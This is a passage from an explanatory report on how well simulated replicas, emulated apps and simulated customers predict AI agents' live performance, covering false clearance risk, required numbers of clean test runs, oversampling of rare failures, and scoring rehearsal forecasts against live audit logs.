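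The phone results are encouraging, because success rates on the imitation apps were close to those on the real ones, both for a small model and for the same model after training in the simulator. But the phone test had only 59 tasks with one attempt at each, so the 72.9% success rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. The team also left out eight tasks because they involved irreversible actions or account data it couldn't reproduce, and tasks like these most need testing on a copy first. Successful runs took about 20% more steps on the real phone, which gives an agent more opportunities to make mistakes.

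All 240 smart-home trials passed in the simulator, but a camera recorded 42 brief failures. For example, when an agent switched off a light and checked it a tenth of a second later, the software usually reported it as off while the camera still showed it on. Every light was in the right state a moment later. Stripe's delayed search results, mentioned earlier, are a similar problem.

Zhan and colleagues call the share of passes on the copy that turn into live failures the "false clearance risk":

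F = P(live run fails | run on the copy passes).

Here F was 42 out of 240, or 17.5%, counting brief failures, and zero counting only the final state of the lights. A figure like this therefore applies only to a particular check at a particular time. The team also tried a second simulator, which never disagreed with the first on the cases both covered and missed the same failures. Two replicas built from the same documentation could likewise agree and both be wrong.

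### Simulated customers and real ones

Zhou and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, all dealing with the same GPT-5.2 agent. The agent succeeded more often when most general-purpose models played the user than when people did. The models tended to supply all the details at once and stay polite when the agent made mistakes. 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Asking a simulator to behave more like a person improved some of its habits, but in a small trial it predicted the agent's success less accurately.

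An average can also hide large errors. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty, on which a GPT-4o agent had succeeded with a simulated customer in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of attempts. The average was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% with people in the United States. To compare the levels, they used

error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ the level's share of the human conversations. The result was 15.1 percentage points, about three times the difference between the averages. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, the figure with people was 39%. Chance explains part of this, since a task that failed five times in a row may simply have been unlucky.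 Still, a company that used the simulation to decide which jobs to give the agent would make some poor choices.

The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and tests with simulated customers predicted its results less accurately for African American Vernacular English speakers. A company whose customers write in several dialects or languages should check each large group separately.

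### What replicas tend to leave out

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark from the *ClawsBench* of the earlier sections, tested agents on 144 live websites. The agents filled in real forms for purchases, bookings and job applications, and a browser extension blocked the final request before it reached the site. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the 153 tasks, far below its results on test websites. The live and test websites had different tasks, so the difference in results doesn't measure the error of any copy. But the recordings show obstacles that replicas rarely include, such as bot detection and identity checks. Many runs also stopped at the last confirmation page.

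Like a client-side dry run, this method can't show how the site would have answered the blocked request. It also works only when a single request commits the action, and the invoice agent makes 40 separate writes.

Sometimes a simulation has almost no real-world results to compare it with. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulated job based on one agent's attempt to get work done by real people in a city. That is the only real attempt, and *Memphis* states that there is no evidence that scores in the simulation predict success with real workers.

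### How many clean runs are enough

By the formula given earlier for small live trials, 300 clean runs put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. Solving that formula for n gives the number of clean runs needed to rule out a failure rate above p:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

A rate of 1 in 10,000 gives 29,956, or about 30,000 clean runs. The numbers rise if some runs fail.

| Failures in the series | Runs needed to rule out a rate above 1% | Runs needed to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 |
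|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | 473 | About 47,400 |
| 2 | 628 | About 63,000 |

If the tester repairs the agent after a failure, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

Only fast copies make 30,000 test runs practical. Wu and colleagues ran 256 phone tasks in about six minutes on one server. At that speed, 30,000 runs would take about 12 hours, compared with more than 2,000 years in a Salesforce Full sandbox refreshed before every run.

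The formulas also assume independent runs. Suppose the tester repeats each of 30 scenarios ten times. If m is the number of repeats and ρ the correlation between repeats of the same scenario, a common approximation for the effective number of runs is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With n = 300, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 55, which raises the upper bound from 1% to over 5%. Adding new scenarios is usually more useful than repeating existing ones.

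### Why the bound holds only for the copy

Even 30,000 independent runs say nothing about how the live service differs from the copy. If C is the failure rate on the copy and F the false clearance risk, the live failure rate L satisfies

L ≤ C + F.

This holds because every live failure occurs on a task that either fails on the copy too or passes there. A series of 30,000 runs on the copy without a failure puts C below 0.01%, but bounding F requires live runs. If ten tasks pass both on the copy and live, F could still be as high as 26%, and getting it below 1% takes about 300 such tasks. By then the live runs alone are enough to put L below about 1%, and the other 29,700 runs on the copy have barely changed the bound. Long series on a copy are valuable mainly because they find failures that the company can fix before going live. They can't make up for the replica's own errors, which accumulate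 over a run as described earlier.

Rare failures need a different approach from adding runs. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest deliberately sampling more of the risky cases and then correcting for the oversampling.

For the invoice agent, suppose 2% of live invoices have a payment in progress. The tester makes half the test invoices of this kind, and the agent fails on 10% of them and on 0.5% of the others. The test as a whole shows a failure rate of 5.25%, but the expected live rate is

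0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.69%.

This corrects for the different mix of tasks. It doesn't correct for a copy that handles payments in progress wrongly.

### Checking forecasts against live logs

The company can find out how good its copy is by treating each rehearsal as a forecast and keeping score.

1. Before the live run, write down what the copy predicts: the records that will change, the messages that will go out, and the share of requests that the service will refuse. Save the versions of the agent and the copy, and don't edit the forecast afterwards.
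2. After the live run, apply the same checks to the audit log and the outgoing mail. If the log doesn't cover something, record it as unknown. Zhan and colleagues exclude such cases from the agreement rate but report how many there were, so that missing evidence can't pass for a correct forecast.
3. Count the tasks that passed on both sides, failed on both, or passed on only one. The live failures among tasks that passed on the copy give the false clearance risk.
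4. Look for live effects that no forecast mentioned, such as a notice to customers. These often point to a rule missing from the copy.
5. Restore the copy to the state before the live run and repeat the live tasks there. This separates differences in the tasks from differences in the environment.

The last step uses the same breakdown as OpenAI's study. Suppose the tester forecast from the rehearsal that the live service would refuse 2% of voids (A), but the service refused 8% (L). When the live invoices are run on the copy, it refuses 3% (B). A / B is 2/3 and B / L is 3/8, and their product, 1/4, is the ratio of forecast to result. The test invoices were somewhat too easy, but most of the error comes from the copy. The tester should look up the refused voids in the live log and add the missing conditions to the copy.

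A simulated comparison between two versions of an agent can be checked only against a live comparison of the same two versions. At Nubank, Alcobaça and colleagues found in simulation that a revised agent made fewer unnecessary transfers to staff than the first version. The live trial described earlier used an older product for comparison instead of that first version, so it can't confirm the simulated difference. One suitable measure of agreement, used in *SimGym* (2026), a simulator of online shoppers, is the share of shops in which a new design changes simulated and real behaviour in the same direction.

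A few live results can also correct an estimate from many runs on the copy. Suppose the agent fails in 2% of 1,000 runs on the copy. The company then carries out 50 of the same tasks live, and the agent fails on three of them, compared with one on the copy. A simple corrected estimate is

2% + (3 − 1) / 50 = 6%.

With so few live tasks, the estimate is still rough. The runs on the copy make it more precise only if they predict individual live results well enough. If live and copy results have the same variance, this correction gives a more precise estimate than the live runs alone only when their correlation is above one half, however many runs the copy provides. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SureSim, a more refined method from robotics with a similar limit. Extra simulated runs added no precision when simulated and real results correlated poorly.

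Comparison of test forecasts with live behaviour has to continue after the forecasts first prove accurate, because live conditions change. In OpenAI's data, rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. A new model, a vendor update or an edited approval rule is a reason to check the forecasts again.

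Live logs contain only the actions that the company allowed after the rehearsal, so they can show false clearances but not false alarms. If the copy wrongly refuses to void an invoice and the company then drops that invoice from the job, nobody learns that the live service would have accepted the request. To find such errors, an employee can try to void some of the refused invoices by hand and record whether the live service accepts.
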